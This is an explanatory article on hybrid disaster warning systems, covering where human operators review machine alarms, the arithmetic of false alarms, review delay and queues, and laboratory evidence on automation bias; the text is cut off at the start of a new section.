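# Human checks on automated disaster alerts: how hybrid warning systems work and how reliable they are

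## How a disaster alert is made and where a person can check it

A disaster warning system consists of the instruments, software, people and communication channels that authorities use to warn people of a danger before it arrives. Countries run such systems for hazards such as earthquakes, tsunamis, tornadoes, hurricanes, wildfires and floods. Software now does much of the monitoring, and raises a machine alarm when data from seismometers, cameras, river gauges or weather forecasts point to a possible danger. The public alert is the message that people at risk get by phone, siren, radio or television. Before it is sent, an operator (a dispatcher, forecaster or duty scientist) often judges whether to believe the machine alarm.

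An operator can stop a mistaken alarm before it reaches the public, but checking takes time, and operators sometimes block correct alarms or let mistaken ones through. Whether the check is worth the delay depends on how often the automated system is wrong, how well operators spot its errors, and how much time there is before the hazard strikes.

### From sensor to public alert

*Early warning of complex climate risk with integrated artificial intelligence* (Reichstein, Benson and colleagues, 2025) describes weather warning as a chain that runs from observation, through forecasts of the weather, the hazard and its impact, to a warning and a decision. The chain works about as well as its weakest step. In the July 2021 flood in Germany's Ahr valley, the weather services' forecast and warning were correct and on time, but the impact came as a surprise and the preventive measures were inadequate.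 An operator's role is easier to see if the same chain is divided into seven steps: sensing, detection or forecast, review, decision, wording, sending and, if the alert was wrong, cancellation.

Sensing is automatic, but most of it doesn't use what people would call AI. A seismometer records ground motion, a gauge records a river's height, and both transmit their readings.

Earthquake detection was automated long before machine learning was used for it. The classic detector divides the signal's average strength over a short recent window by its average over a longer one, and triggers when the ratio exceeds a set value. *Evaluating PhaseNet on Teleseismic Data with MsPASS* (2026) traces such detectors back to the earliest days of digital seismology, when real-time processing relied mainly on them. Deep-learning models emerged as an alternative in the past decade. One of them, PhaseNet, analyzes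 short recordings of ground motion and estimates the probability that each sample belongs to a P wave (the fast first wave of an earthquake), an S wave (the slower one that follows) or noise. Such models can perform poorly on waveforms unlike those in their training data.

After detecting an event, a program has to estimate how severe it is, and the method for this may also be quite simple. ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system of the US Geological Survey (USGS), uses an algorithm named EPIC. According to the Southern California Seismic Network, one of the regional networks that supply ShakeAlert's data, EPIC estimates magnitude from the peak ground displacement in the first few seconds of P waves, using a formula fitted to past earthquakes. In ShakeAlert's published diagram of its processing, one program combines the estimates from EPIC and two other algorithms, and another predicts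 the shaking. Finally, a "decision module" compares the result with fixed thresholds and publishes a message if the result passes them.

SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by European science academies for the European Commission, counts rule-based systems as AI only if they have some capacity for learning or reasoning. By that definition, a rule such as "if the magnitude exceeds this value, publish" is automation without AI, so an alert can reach millions of phones without human review or AI.

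Hurricane forecasters use three kinds of automated models. Physical models solve the equations of the atmosphere on supercomputers, statistical models rely on how past storms behaved, and AI models learn far more complicated patterns from far larger datasets. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in operations in June 2025. In 2026 it added Google DeepMind's model to some of the blended forecasts that guide its specialists. DeepMind's researchers found that their model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Dan Brown, who heads the center's operations division, told reporters that individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next, so specialists decide which models suit a given storm and how to blend them. Brown represents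 the specialists whose judgment is at issue, but the models' instability is a concrete reason to keep specialists involved.

Review and decision are separate steps, even where one person does both. An operator first judges whether the machine's alarm is right, and then someone with the authority to warn decides whether to alert people, whom to alert, and how strongly. A correct river forecast may call for no alert if nobody lives on the flood plain. Because the steps are separate, a warning can also stall after a scientist has confirmed the danger, while an official elsewhere decides what to do.

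Wording the alert used to be the step that relied most on people, except where seconds count and the text has to be written in advance, but this is changing. Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, reports that most emergency agencies do not permit staff to use generative AI, yet most experts believe its use is already pervasive in state and local departments. One county emergency manager in Alabama published a meteorologically incorrect graphic, made by a chatbot, of the winds that Hurricane Isaias might bring.

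Alerts in the United States go out through the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) operates. IPAWS authenticates and validates an alert, then distributes it to phones, broadcasters, weather radio and internet services (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Authentication confirms that the sender has the right to send the alert, but not that the danger is real. FEMA's *Updating and Canceling Alerts* (2020) states that the program office "does not decide if an alert is accurate." Any check on the content therefore has to happen before the alert reaches IPAWS.

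Surveys of the research suggest that machine learning is used mostly in the early stages of the warning chain. *The role of artificial intelligence for early warning systems* (Tiggeloven, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 324 papers and classed 55% under knowledge of risk, 38% under monitoring and forecasting, 6% under communication and 1% under preparedness and response. About 79% of the study locations were research case studies, and only the remainder had an implemented system or a prototype. These figures describe published research, so they are weak evidence of what agencies use. They can also lag behind practice, since the same review notes that several operational systems already use language models to translate warnings. Still, ITU's *Artificial intelligence for communications* (2025), a technical report from the UN's telecommunications agency, shows a similar pattern. None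 of the projects it collected used AI to transmit warnings or to guide the public's response. Both works divide early warning into four parts, and neither treats the operator's review as a separate part.

### Where the operator stands

Designers can have an operator check alerts in three ways. With approval before release, an operator must approve a public alert before it goes out. With release unless stopped, the alert goes out after a set time unless an operator blocks it. With cancellation after release, the machine sends the alert at once and people withdraw it if it proves wrong.

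The designs differ most when the operator does nothing, whether from absence, overload or doubt. If the operator must approve an alert before release, no alert goes out, even for a real event. If the alert is released unless the operator stops it within a set time, it goes out when that time ends, so the check delays it by no more than that. If the operator can only cancel an alert after release, the check adds no delay, but every false alarm reaches the public and stays uncorrected if the operator does nothing.

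SAPEA uses more common terms that nearly match the ones here. A "human-in-the-loop" system requires human approval, which corresponds to approval before release. In a "human-on-the-loop" system, the machine acts within limits while a supervisor watches and can override it, which corresponds to release unless stopped. A "human-out-of-the-loop" system runs without routine oversight, though people can switch it off. Cancellation after release falls somewhere between the last two, depending on whether anyone is watching.

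SAPEA adds that requiring approval keeps the decision in human hands only if the operator can understand and question the machine's output. An operator who cannot may develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, without enough checking. SAPEA found no evidence yet on which degree of control suits which use in a crisis. European law does not settle the question either. By SAPEA's reading, the EU's AI Act rules out fully autonomous operation for "high-risk" systems, but as of December 2025 the list of high-risk uses covered general disaster early warning only if the tool directly affected the dispatch of emergency services.

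People also take part in a fourth way, by setting thresholds in advance. According to the Southern California Seismic Network, the USGS sends automatic messages to technical partners when an estimated earthquake meets predetermined criteria, and the partners pass the alert on. A lower threshold catches more real events but also produces more false alarms. The people who set it can spend months on the decision and study old records, which an operator responding to a live alarm cannot do. However, they cannot notice when a particular signal looks odd, because nobody reviews the individual earthquake before the messages go out.

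### Counting hits and false alarms

To judge any of these designs one has to count, and the usual tool is a table with two rows and two columns. Suppose a town's flood system examines 1,000 days, with these invented results:

| | Flood | No flood | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Alert** | 16 (hits) | 24 (false alarms) | 40 |
| **No alert** | 4 (misses) | 956 (correct silences) | 960 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

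The hit rate is the share of events for which an alert went out (16 of 20, or 80%). The false alarm ratio is the share of alerts that no event followed (24 of 40, or 60%). The false alarm rate is the share of occasions without an event that still had an alert (24 of 980, or about 2.4%). The base rate is the share of all occasions on which a flood occurred (20 of 1,000, or 2%).

The same system therefore has a "false alarm" figure of 60% or of 2.4%, and both are correct. They differ so much because floods are rare. Residents see only the alerts, so they experience the 60%, while an engineer testing the detector may well report the 2.4%. The names are easy to confuse. The software manual *Appendix C Verification Measures* gives "False Alarm Rate" as another name for the probability of false detection, and lists the false alarm ratio separately under the abbreviation FAR, which could stand for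 either. The Japan Meteorological Agency, in JMA (2019), defines the ratio as above but notes that some calculations divide by the total number of cases instead, which would turn the town's 60% into 2.4% under the same name. Even specialists make mistakes with these measures, and the corrigendum *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) explains that its researchers had laid out the two-by-two table the wrong way round in their earlier work on the subject.

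Overall accuracy is misleading for rare events. The town's system was right on 972 of 1,000 days, but a system that never issued an alert would have been right on 980 and missed every event.

An operator who only reviews machine alarms can move cases from the top row of the table to the bottom one. Blocking a false alarm turns it into a correct silence, and blocking a hit turns it into a miss. The four existing misses produced no alarm to review, so the operator could catch them only by watching the river independently. If the operator cancels alerts after release instead of blocking them, the 24 false alarms also stay in the count, because the public has already received them.

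### Lead time and review delay

Lead time is the time between the public alert and the arrival of the danger. Review delay is the time that the operator's check adds before release, and it reduces the lead time by the same amount. If an earthquake's shaking will reach a town 30 seconds after the machine alarm, and sending the alert takes 5 seconds, residents have 25 seconds of warning without review and 5 seconds if an operator spends 20 seconds checking the data. For a flood six hours away, a half-hour review uses a twelfth of the available time.

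Google's models can forecast urban flash floods up to 24 hours ahead, river floods up to seven days ahead and cyclones up to 15 days ahead, according to the company's own figures in *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (Matias and Brandt, 2026). Residents get less warning than this because officials first review the forecast, wait for it to become more certain and decide to act.

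### Why nobody can recall a phone alert

Most phone alerts travel by cell broadcast. Masts transmit one message to every compatible phone in range, as a radio station does, instead of sending a separate text to each phone. According to the GSMA (2023), the mobile operators' trade body, a broadcast can reach millions of phones within a few seconds, and it neither adds to network congestion nor is affected by it. Masts can repeat the message for people who enter the area later, and phones that have already shown it do not show it again.

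The American version is Wireless Emergency Alerts. The FCC's *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026), an order from the US communications regulator, describes how an authority writes the alert, IPAWS passes it to the carriers, and the carriers broadcast it. A message can be up to 360 characters long. It must cover the whole target area and reach no more than a tenth of a mile beyond it, with exceptions for older equipment and for phones that have location services off. People can opt out of everything except the National Alert. In letters from 2021 that the FCC cites, AT&T said it repeated alerts every 60 seconds, while Verizon said it repeated them once, after a minute. A driver who entered the area ten minutes after the first broadcast could have received the alert on one network and missed it on the other. The FCC has proposed making repetition consistent across carriers.

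None of these systems can recall an alert once it is sent. It is already on people's screens, and because the masts broadcast to an area, there is no list of recipients to contact. Canceling stops the repeats and removes the alert from online feeds, but FEMA warns that the public gets no notice of the cancellation. "Cancellation after release" therefore requires a new alert to correct the first. Someone must write and send it, and it will miss anyone who has since left the area or switched alerts off. Broadcasters typically play an alert once and have no duty to pass on local corrections.

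### Seconds, minutes, hours

Which design is feasible depends largely on how much time the hazard leaves. For earthquakes, Tiggeloven and colleagues put the gap between detection and impact at often only seconds, so the system sends the alert automatically and people can only cancel it. Tsunamis from nearby earthquakes and tornadoes leave minutes, enough for a duty scientist or forecaster to look at the evidence briefly. With wildfire cameras, the time varies. An analyst who confirms smoke early may give people downwind hours of warning or only minutes, depending on the wind. Floods usually leave hours to days, so if an approval comes too late, the speed of the flood is unlikely to be the reason. For any hazard, the official who has to send an evacuation order can be the main cause of delay. When a language model drafts the warning, the operator has to check the text as well as the danger.

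## When a second check pays: the arithmetic of false alarms and delay

When an operator reviews machine alarms, two detectors work in series. The machine examines every camera image or gauge reading, and the operator examines only the cases it flags. Both sometimes fail to tell a real danger from something that looks like one.

The standard mathematics for such judgments is signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s. It separates a detector's sensitivity (how well it tells events from non-events) from its threshold (how much evidence it needs before it reports an event). An engineer can make a smoke detector easier to trigger without making it better at detecting smoke. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) traces the study of people and alarms as joint detectors to work by Pollack and Madans in 1964.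 *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) analyzed the arrangement in detail, with factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms in mind. In these settings, an automatic monitor alerts a person, who inspects the data and confirms or rejects the alarm.

### Two detectors in series

Let p be the base rate, H the machine's hit rate and F its false alarm rate. The operator confirms a share h of the true alarms and a share f of the false ones. If alerts need approval before release, the public gets one only when the machine raises an alarm and the operator confirms it, so the system has a hit rate of H·h and a false alarm rate of F·f.

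Since h cannot exceed 1, the review can lower the machine's hit rate but never raise it. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about doctors who require two positive tests before a diagnosis.

In this invented example, software checks an image from each of 1,000 wildfire cameras every two minutes, or 720,000 images a day. Ten fires start each day, and for simplicity each counts as one image. With a false-alarm rate (F) of 1 in 10,000 and a hit rate (H) of 0.9, the software raises an average of 72 false alarms and 9 true ones a day, and misses one fire. Only 11% of its alarms are true. An operator then reviews the alarms and passes 95% of the true ones (h = 0.95) and 5% of the false ones (f = 0.05). That leaves an average of 3.6 false alerts and 8.55 true ones, so 70% of alerts are true, but expected missed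 fires rise from 1 to 1.45. The operator blocks about 152 false alarms for every real fire blocked by mistake.

A machine that raises a false alarm once in 10,000 looks still produces mostly false alarms when it makes almost 720,000 looks a day with nothing to find and only ten with a real event. That works out to about 72 false alarms a day and at most ten correct ones. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) describes this base-rate effect in cars, where even a sensitive alarm with a low false alarm rate is mostly wrong if collisions are rare enough.

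Before any alarm, the odds that an image shows a new fire are about 1 to 72,000. A machine alarm multiplies those odds by H/F, which is 9,000, to give 1 to 8. The operator's confirmation multiplies them by h/f, which is 19, to give 19 to 8. Most of the increase comes from the machine. If the same operator checked all 720,000 images with the same error rates, they would report about 36,000 false fires a day.

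The base rate also changes with the season. On a wet day with a single fire, the same machine and operator, working just as accurately, would produce 3.6 false alerts and 0.86 true ones, so only 19% of the confirmed alerts would be true.

### How strict should the machine be?

Crediting the operator with the whole drop from 72 false alerts to 3.6 would be generous, because an engineer could also have reduced them by raising the machine's threshold, though that would have lost some hits too.

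Comparing the options fairly requires a measure of sensitivity that does not depend on the threshold. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, use the usual measure, d′ ("d-prime"), which is z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate). Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of zero means performance is no better than guessing. The camera software has a d′ of 5.0, the operator 3.3, and the two together 5.5.

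If the bell-curve assumption holds, d′ also gives the results at other thresholds:

| Setup | Alarms to review per day | False alerts | True alerts | Missed fires |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Machine alone | 0 | 72 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Stricter machine alone | 0 | 29 | 8.55 | 1.45 |
| Original machine with operator | 81 | 3.6 | 8.55 | 1.45 |
| More sensitive setting with operator | 295 | 14 | 9.0 | 1.0 |

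A stricter machine with no operator would match the reviewed system's hit rate and send 29 false alerts a day. The operator therefore accounts for the drop from 29 to 3.6, which is still large but smaller than the drop from 72 to 3.6.

The last row illustrates the main result of Sorkin and Woods. Designers usually choose the threshold that would be best if the machine worked alone, but a less strict one is better when an operator reviews the alerts. In the example, the machine then catches 95% of fires, and after review the system misses no more fires than the original machine did alone, with a fifth as many false alerts. So an operator's check need not lower the overall hit rate, provided that someone adjusts the machine's threshold to allow for it.

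However, the operator's workload rises from 81 alarms a day to 295, and only about 3% of the 295 are real. The example assumes that the operator stays equally accurate, but the laboratory experiments in the next section give reason to doubt this. Sorkin and Woods advised setting the threshold with the operator's workload in mind. Wickens and Colcombe draw the stricter conclusion from the same analysis that a person with an alarm may outperform a person without one only if the alarm's false alarm rate is fairly low.

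A second detector also adds little if it is much worse than the first. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best possible result when a person combines a yes-or-no alarm with independent information. Two detectors that each have a d′ of 1 reach about 1.3 together. But a machine with a d′ of 2 and a person with a d′ of 1 reach only 2.06, even if the person gives the alarm exactly the right weight. People who trust a good machine too little override it and do worse than the machine would alone.

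### The price of delay

We have so far assumed that the review takes no time. Let B(T) be the value of a correct alert with lead time T, C the cost of a false alert, and d the review delay. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) gives a general form of the comparison, the "expected cost of delayed action", which is the value of the best action now minus the value of the best action later.

Without a check, the average value of the system on each occasion is

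p·H·B(T) − (1−p)·F·C.

With approval before release it is

p·H·h·B(T−d) − (1−p)·F·f·C.

The check pays when the second expression is larger than the first, which means when

**(1−p)·F·(1−f)·C > p·H·[B(T) − h·B(T−d)].**

The left side is the cost of the false alerts that the operator stops. The right side is the value lost on real events because the operator blocks some alerts and delays the rest. Neither side includes the operator's wages.

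In the camera example, if the delay did no harm, the check would pay as long as a true alert was worth less than 152 times the cost of a false one. Delay lowers that limit. Take the earthquake from the previous section, where a 20-second review cuts the warning from 25 seconds to 5, and suppose that the shorter warning is worth a fifth as much. Then take the flood six hours away, with a half-hour review, and suppose that the alert keeps 98% of its value. With the same operator, the check pays only if a true alert is worth less than this many times the cost of a false one:

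| | Machine with 8 false alarms per true one | Machine with 1 false alarm per true one |
|---|---:|---:|
| Earthquake, seconds away | 9.4 | 1.2 |
| Flood, hours away | 110 | 14 |

If the benefit of a true alert is 50 times the harm of a false one, the operator should review flood alarms from the less reliable machine and send those from the more reliable machine straight out. For the earthquake, review isn't justified for either machine. If the review takes longer than the lead time, B(T−d) is zero, and the checked system does only harm, through the false alerts that pass review and the true ones that arrive too late.

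Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, also rule out human approval for earthquake alerts, and their simulations suggest that it would leave much of the error in place anyway. The simulated system had each earthquake's final size and position immediately. Even then, the shaking at a given spot typically varies around the prediction by a factor of two. For very strong shaking (20% of the acceleration of gravity), excluding cases where no alert was needed or sent, 63% of outcomes were missed alerts, 25% were correct alerts and the rest were false alerts. An operator who confirmed that the earthquake was real would have corrected none of these errors. A low alert threshold, set in advance, helps users who can tolerate false alerts, meaning those with a small C in the inequality.

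*Estimating the benefits of single value and probability forecasting for flood warning* (Verkade and Werner, 2011) estimates how much flood damage residents could avoid with more warning time on the White Cart Water, a fast-rising river in Glasgow. With perfect forecasts, and before counting the cost of responding, they would avoid 2% of the expected annual damage with one hour of warning, 3% with two or three hours, 9% with four, and 11% with five or six. The percentage rises in steps because more time lets people save additional categories of belongings.

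By this estimate, a one-hour review that starts six hours before the flood therefore doesn't reduce the avoided damage. Starting the same review four hours before the flood cuts the avoided damage from about £35,000 a year to £10,600, a loss of 70%. A manager who knows only the average length of a review can't tell whether reviews are causing this loss.

An operator who waits for the next forecast loses time but may get a better h and f. When Verkade and Werner reran an ordinary single-value forecast over almost 11 years, it scored 6 hits and 9 misses at six hours ahead, and 8 hits and 6 misses at five. Those numbers are small, but *Reliability of Flood Warning Systems* also describes a basic trade-off between reliability and lead time for Milton, a river town in Pennsylvania. Krzysztofowicz (1993), in *A theory of flood warning systems*, had already included such choices in a theory with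 a monitor, a forecaster and a decider, meant for small communities whose flood forecasts come late and with large uncertainties.

The cost of a false alert also differs from person to person. By the rule that Verkade and Werner derive, people should respond when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of responding divided by the loss that responding would avoid. A fire crew for whom this ratio is 5% should set out on an unreviewed camera alarm, which is true 11% of the time. A factory that would lose half as much by shutting down as it would save should wait for the operator, whose confirmation raises the probability to 70%. An agency could serve both by sending raw alarms to the crews and only confirmed ones to the public. (C is not fixed over time either, if false alerts make people less willing to respond to the next one. The section on tornado warnings covers the evidence for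 that.)

### When alarms have to wait

An operator may already be busy when an alarm arrives, so the delay includes the wait as well as the review. In the simplest queue model, alarms arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, and one operator reviews them in order and can complete μ an hour on average. The mean time from alarm to decision is then 1/(μ − λ) hours.

If a review takes two minutes on average, one operator can review 30 alarms an hour (μ = 30). The camera example's 81 daily alarms come to about 3.4 an hour, and at that rate the wait and review together average 2.3 minutes. At 25 alarms an hour they average 12 minutes, ten of them spent waiting, even though the operator is still idle a sixth of the time. At 30 alarms an hour, the queue grows without limit.

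The load could easily rise from 3.4 to 25 alarms an hour. The machine's false alarm rate could increase from 1 in 10,000 to about 8 in 10,000, or 75 of the day's 81 alarms could arrive in three windy afternoon hours. In a rush that short, the average delay would approach but not reach the long-run average of 12 minutes.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula in a model of office staff who check AI output. The mean wait before a review starts is

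ρ/(1−ρ) × (1+c²)/2 × mean review time,

where ρ is the share of time that the operator is busy and c² measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). The simplest model has a c² of 1. At 25 alarms an hour, the mean wait falls from ten minutes to five if every review takes exactly two minutes. It rises to 25 minutes if a few difficult cases push c² to 4, even though the average review still takes two minutes. Alarms that come in bursts lengthen the wait further, and fires, aftershocks and storms do tend to come in bursts.

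Longer reviews also bring diminishing returns. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that as a review gets longer, the number of errors surviving it falls exponentially toward a minimum that more checking can't reduce. If every half minute halves the remaining catchable errors, a two-minute review removes 94% of them, and two more minutes remove only another 6% while the rest of the queue waits. In their model, it is therefore rational for reviewers with a backlog to let more low-risk cases through unchecked and spend less time on the others. They derived this result mathematically and did not observe real reviewers doing it.

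Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, also let the machine's reliability change over time. In their model, the best policy sends fewer cases to people as the backlog grows, and more when the machine becomes less reliable. But both can happen at once. A camera model not trained on a certain kind of dust will send the operator many false alarms just when its alarms most need review. If cases arrive fast enough and the machine is unreliable enough, no policy can keep the system safe without the queue growing endlessly. An agency that relies on review therefore has to decide beforehand whether to issue or drop alarms that nobody has time to check.

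### When operator and machine make the same mistakes

The system's false alarm rate is F·f only if f is measured on the machine's own false alarms. If researchers instead set f to how often operators mistakenly see smoke in ordinary images, the calculated rate would be far too low. The images that triggered the machine's false alarms may show fog, dust or low cloud, which an operator who sees only the same image may also mistake for smoke.

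Medical tests show how large the difference can be. Fanshawe and colleagues examined records of people who had taken the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Among 1,299 people without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 (8.5%) the second time. Of the 129 with a false positive on the first test, 63 (49%) tested positive again, compared with the 11 or so expected if the errors had been independent.

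A person looking at a camera image brings knowledge that the software lacks, whereas a repeated stool test only runs the same test again. But if the camera operator's f were 0.49 instead of 0.05, about 35 false alerts a day would remain instead of 3.6, and only a fifth of the remaining alerts would be true.

*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* multiplies the rates of two tests, assuming that their errors are independent, but warns that they may not be. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, adds a covariance term to each product to account for tests that agree more often than chance would predict. When the covariance is positive, the hit rate and the false alarm rate are both higher than the simple products. If the machine and the operator find the same cases easy or hard, the operator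 is less likely to block a real alert, because a fire that is obvious to the machine is usually obvious to the operator too. But the operator, whose job is to stop false alarms, also stops fewer of them.

Programs developed separately can still make the same mistakes. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, recall a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 independently written versions of a program. In a million tests each, the versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and clinical AI may well repeat the pattern. Amoei and colleagues therefore want hospitals to record a doctor's and a model's errors on the same cases before relying on one to catch the other's. Their test needs a lot of data. At the error rates in their example, a pair with independent errors would pass in only 3% of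 audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000.

The camera network in the example would collect 26,000 false alarms in a year, enough to measure f quite well, but a tsunami center will never see enough real tsunamis to measure h that well.

An operator adds most by consulting a source the machine did not use, such as a second camera, a satellite image or a phone call to someone nearby. This takes time, so a better f often comes with a larger d. Using another AI model as the checker is faster, but it risks repeating the first model's errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when one language model checks another, agreement alone cannot show whether both are right or both are wrong. Checks that read the models' internal states instead of their written answers cut false agreement from 13.3% of false claims to 9.1%. The improvement came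 from better accuracy; the errors were at least as correlated as before.

### Putting a time limit on the operator

If the system releases each alert automatically unless an operator stops it, the operator has only a fixed window in which to block it. When a share q of reviews finish in time, the system's hit rate is H·[1 − q(1−h)] and its false alarm rate is F·[1 − q(1−f)].

With a five-minute window in the camera example, q is 89% at 3.4 alarms an hour under the simplest queue model. About 11 false alerts a day go out, compared with 3.6 under approval before release, and expected misses are 1.40 instead of 1.45. At 25 alarms an hour, q falls to 34%, and about two-thirds of the machine's false alarms reach the public. Under approval before release, alarms at that rate would wait 12 minutes on average, and about one in twelve would wait more than half an hour. The choice between more false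 alerts and later alerts again depends on B and C.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI systems that write and test software, requires the window to be longer than a competent reviewer needs. If it can't be, the paper recommends letting the machine act within limits people set beforehand. It suggests comparing the window with the median review time and watching the length of the queue. The median alone would be a poor guide, because half the alarms would go out unreviewed if the window only matched the median time from alarm to decision. Letting an operator release alarms early shortens the delay in clear cases, but unreviewed alarms still wait for the full window.

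If the operator can cancel an alert after its release, the alert keeps its full value B(T). The operator can only reduce C, by cancelling a false alert before people have acted on it for long.

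## How well people check machine alarms: laboratory evidence

The formulas in the previous section need values for h and f, the shares of true and false alarms that the operator confirms. Researchers can measure both in a laboratory, where they know the right answer to every case and decide how often the machine is wrong. But the participants are often students, and the cases are usually medical images, faces or letters on a screen.

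### People, machines and the two together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It reported the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

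People and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). One research team got both outcomes with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate at each task. People detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. They classified photographs of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine, though they did not test this.

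Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the data. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second result rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most of the experiments didn't test the AI alone. The analysis also leaves out simple classifiers and rule-based aids, so the 2024 analysis covers software more like that in many warning systems.

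Neither result applies directly to an operator who reviews alarms. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input, typically on every case. An operator who reviews alarms sees only the cases the machine flags, so the two divide the work. In the 2026 analysis, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but that finding is exploratory. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that divided the work in advance.

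Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) state in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that a person and a machine together are right more often than the machine alone if the person corrects more of the machine's errors than they add by overruling it when it is right. When the event is rare, they expect a rule that requires both to agree, as approval before release does, to do better than a person alone. In seven clinical case studies, they also found that a machine's large advantage can lead people to stop correcting it, which they call a "dominance trap".

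### Accepting a wrong answer

Automation bias is easiest to see in a task that people can do well without help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants sorted invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI offered suggestions, some of them systematically wrong. In the last of three experiments, with 243 people, those who saw the AI's suggestions made more errors than those who worked unaided, even if they had read a warning that the AI could be wrong. In earlier work by the same researchers, participants kept repeating a biased AI's errors after they had stopped using it.

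Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, tested whether the machine's reputation matters. They asked 94 people to decide whether two photographs showed the same man. An AI model gave its own answer, which was right about 93% of the time, but the researchers described its accuracy as 95%, 70% or unknown. Their fitted model implies these results for a typical participant:

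| Stated accuracy of the AI | Participant correct when the AI was right | Participant correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| 95% | 95% | 73% |
| 70% | 94% | 79% |
| Unknown | 95% | 80% |

Overall performance did not differ significantly between the three descriptions. But the 95% figure made people miss more of the AI's errors, which agencies employ operators to catch. When participants did not know the AI's accuracy, 40 of the 94 scored higher than the AI. With the 95% figure, only 30 did, the same number as when they worked without the AI.

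Automation bias doesn't explain the whole drop from 95% to 73%, because a pair of faces that fools the software may be hard for people too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes a cleaner measure. Researchers record each person's judgment before showing the machine's output, then count how often a wrong output makes someone abandon a correct answer. The study also reports that the evidence on time pressure is mixed, so a tsunami scientist with five minutes may not be more prone to automation bias than a flood forecaster with an hour.

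The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's annotations. They were less likely to correct its errors when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favorable view of AI. An alarm screen that lets an operator approve with one click but requires a written reason for every rejection would similarly discourage operators from rejecting false alarms.

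### When real events are rare

Operators can also wrongly reject true alarms, and they are more likely to do so when true alarms are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a well-known experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When researchers slipped a mammogram with a known cancer into a clinic's ordinary workload, trained readers also missed it 30% of the time.

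Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss more targets when targets are rare. As targets became rarer, people demanded more evidence before reporting one. This rise in what signal detection theory calls the threshold was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from everything else, did not change significantly. The average shift in threshold may be overstated, since the smaller studies reported more extreme effects. Caruso and colleagues found no sign that professionals were less affected than novices.

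A machine that filters the cases partly protects the operator from this effect. In the camera example, 11% of the alarms are real at the original setting, but only about 3% are real at the more sensitive one. Wolfe and colleagues found that the miss rate roughly doubled when targets appeared in 1% of images instead of 10%. If the operator's miss rate also doubled, from 5% to 10% of the real fires among the alarms, the more sensitive setting would catch no more fires than the original one, despite the extra alarms to review.

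Caruso and colleagues reported that feedback after every case made the shift larger. They attribute this to the fact that when targets are rare, most feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to expect nothing. A camera analyst who is told each day that the "smoke" they rejected was dust learns to expect the same.

A separate problem is falling vigilance, in which people watching for an occasional signal detect fewer of them as time passes. In Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, people watched a pointer move around a dial in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. Their detection got worse after the first half hour. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments are fleeting, whereas a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A flagged camera image or seismogram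 also stays on the screen, so falling vigilance should be less of a problem for an operator reviewing alarms than for one watching live feeds for events the machine missed.

### Acting on an alarm and trusting its absence

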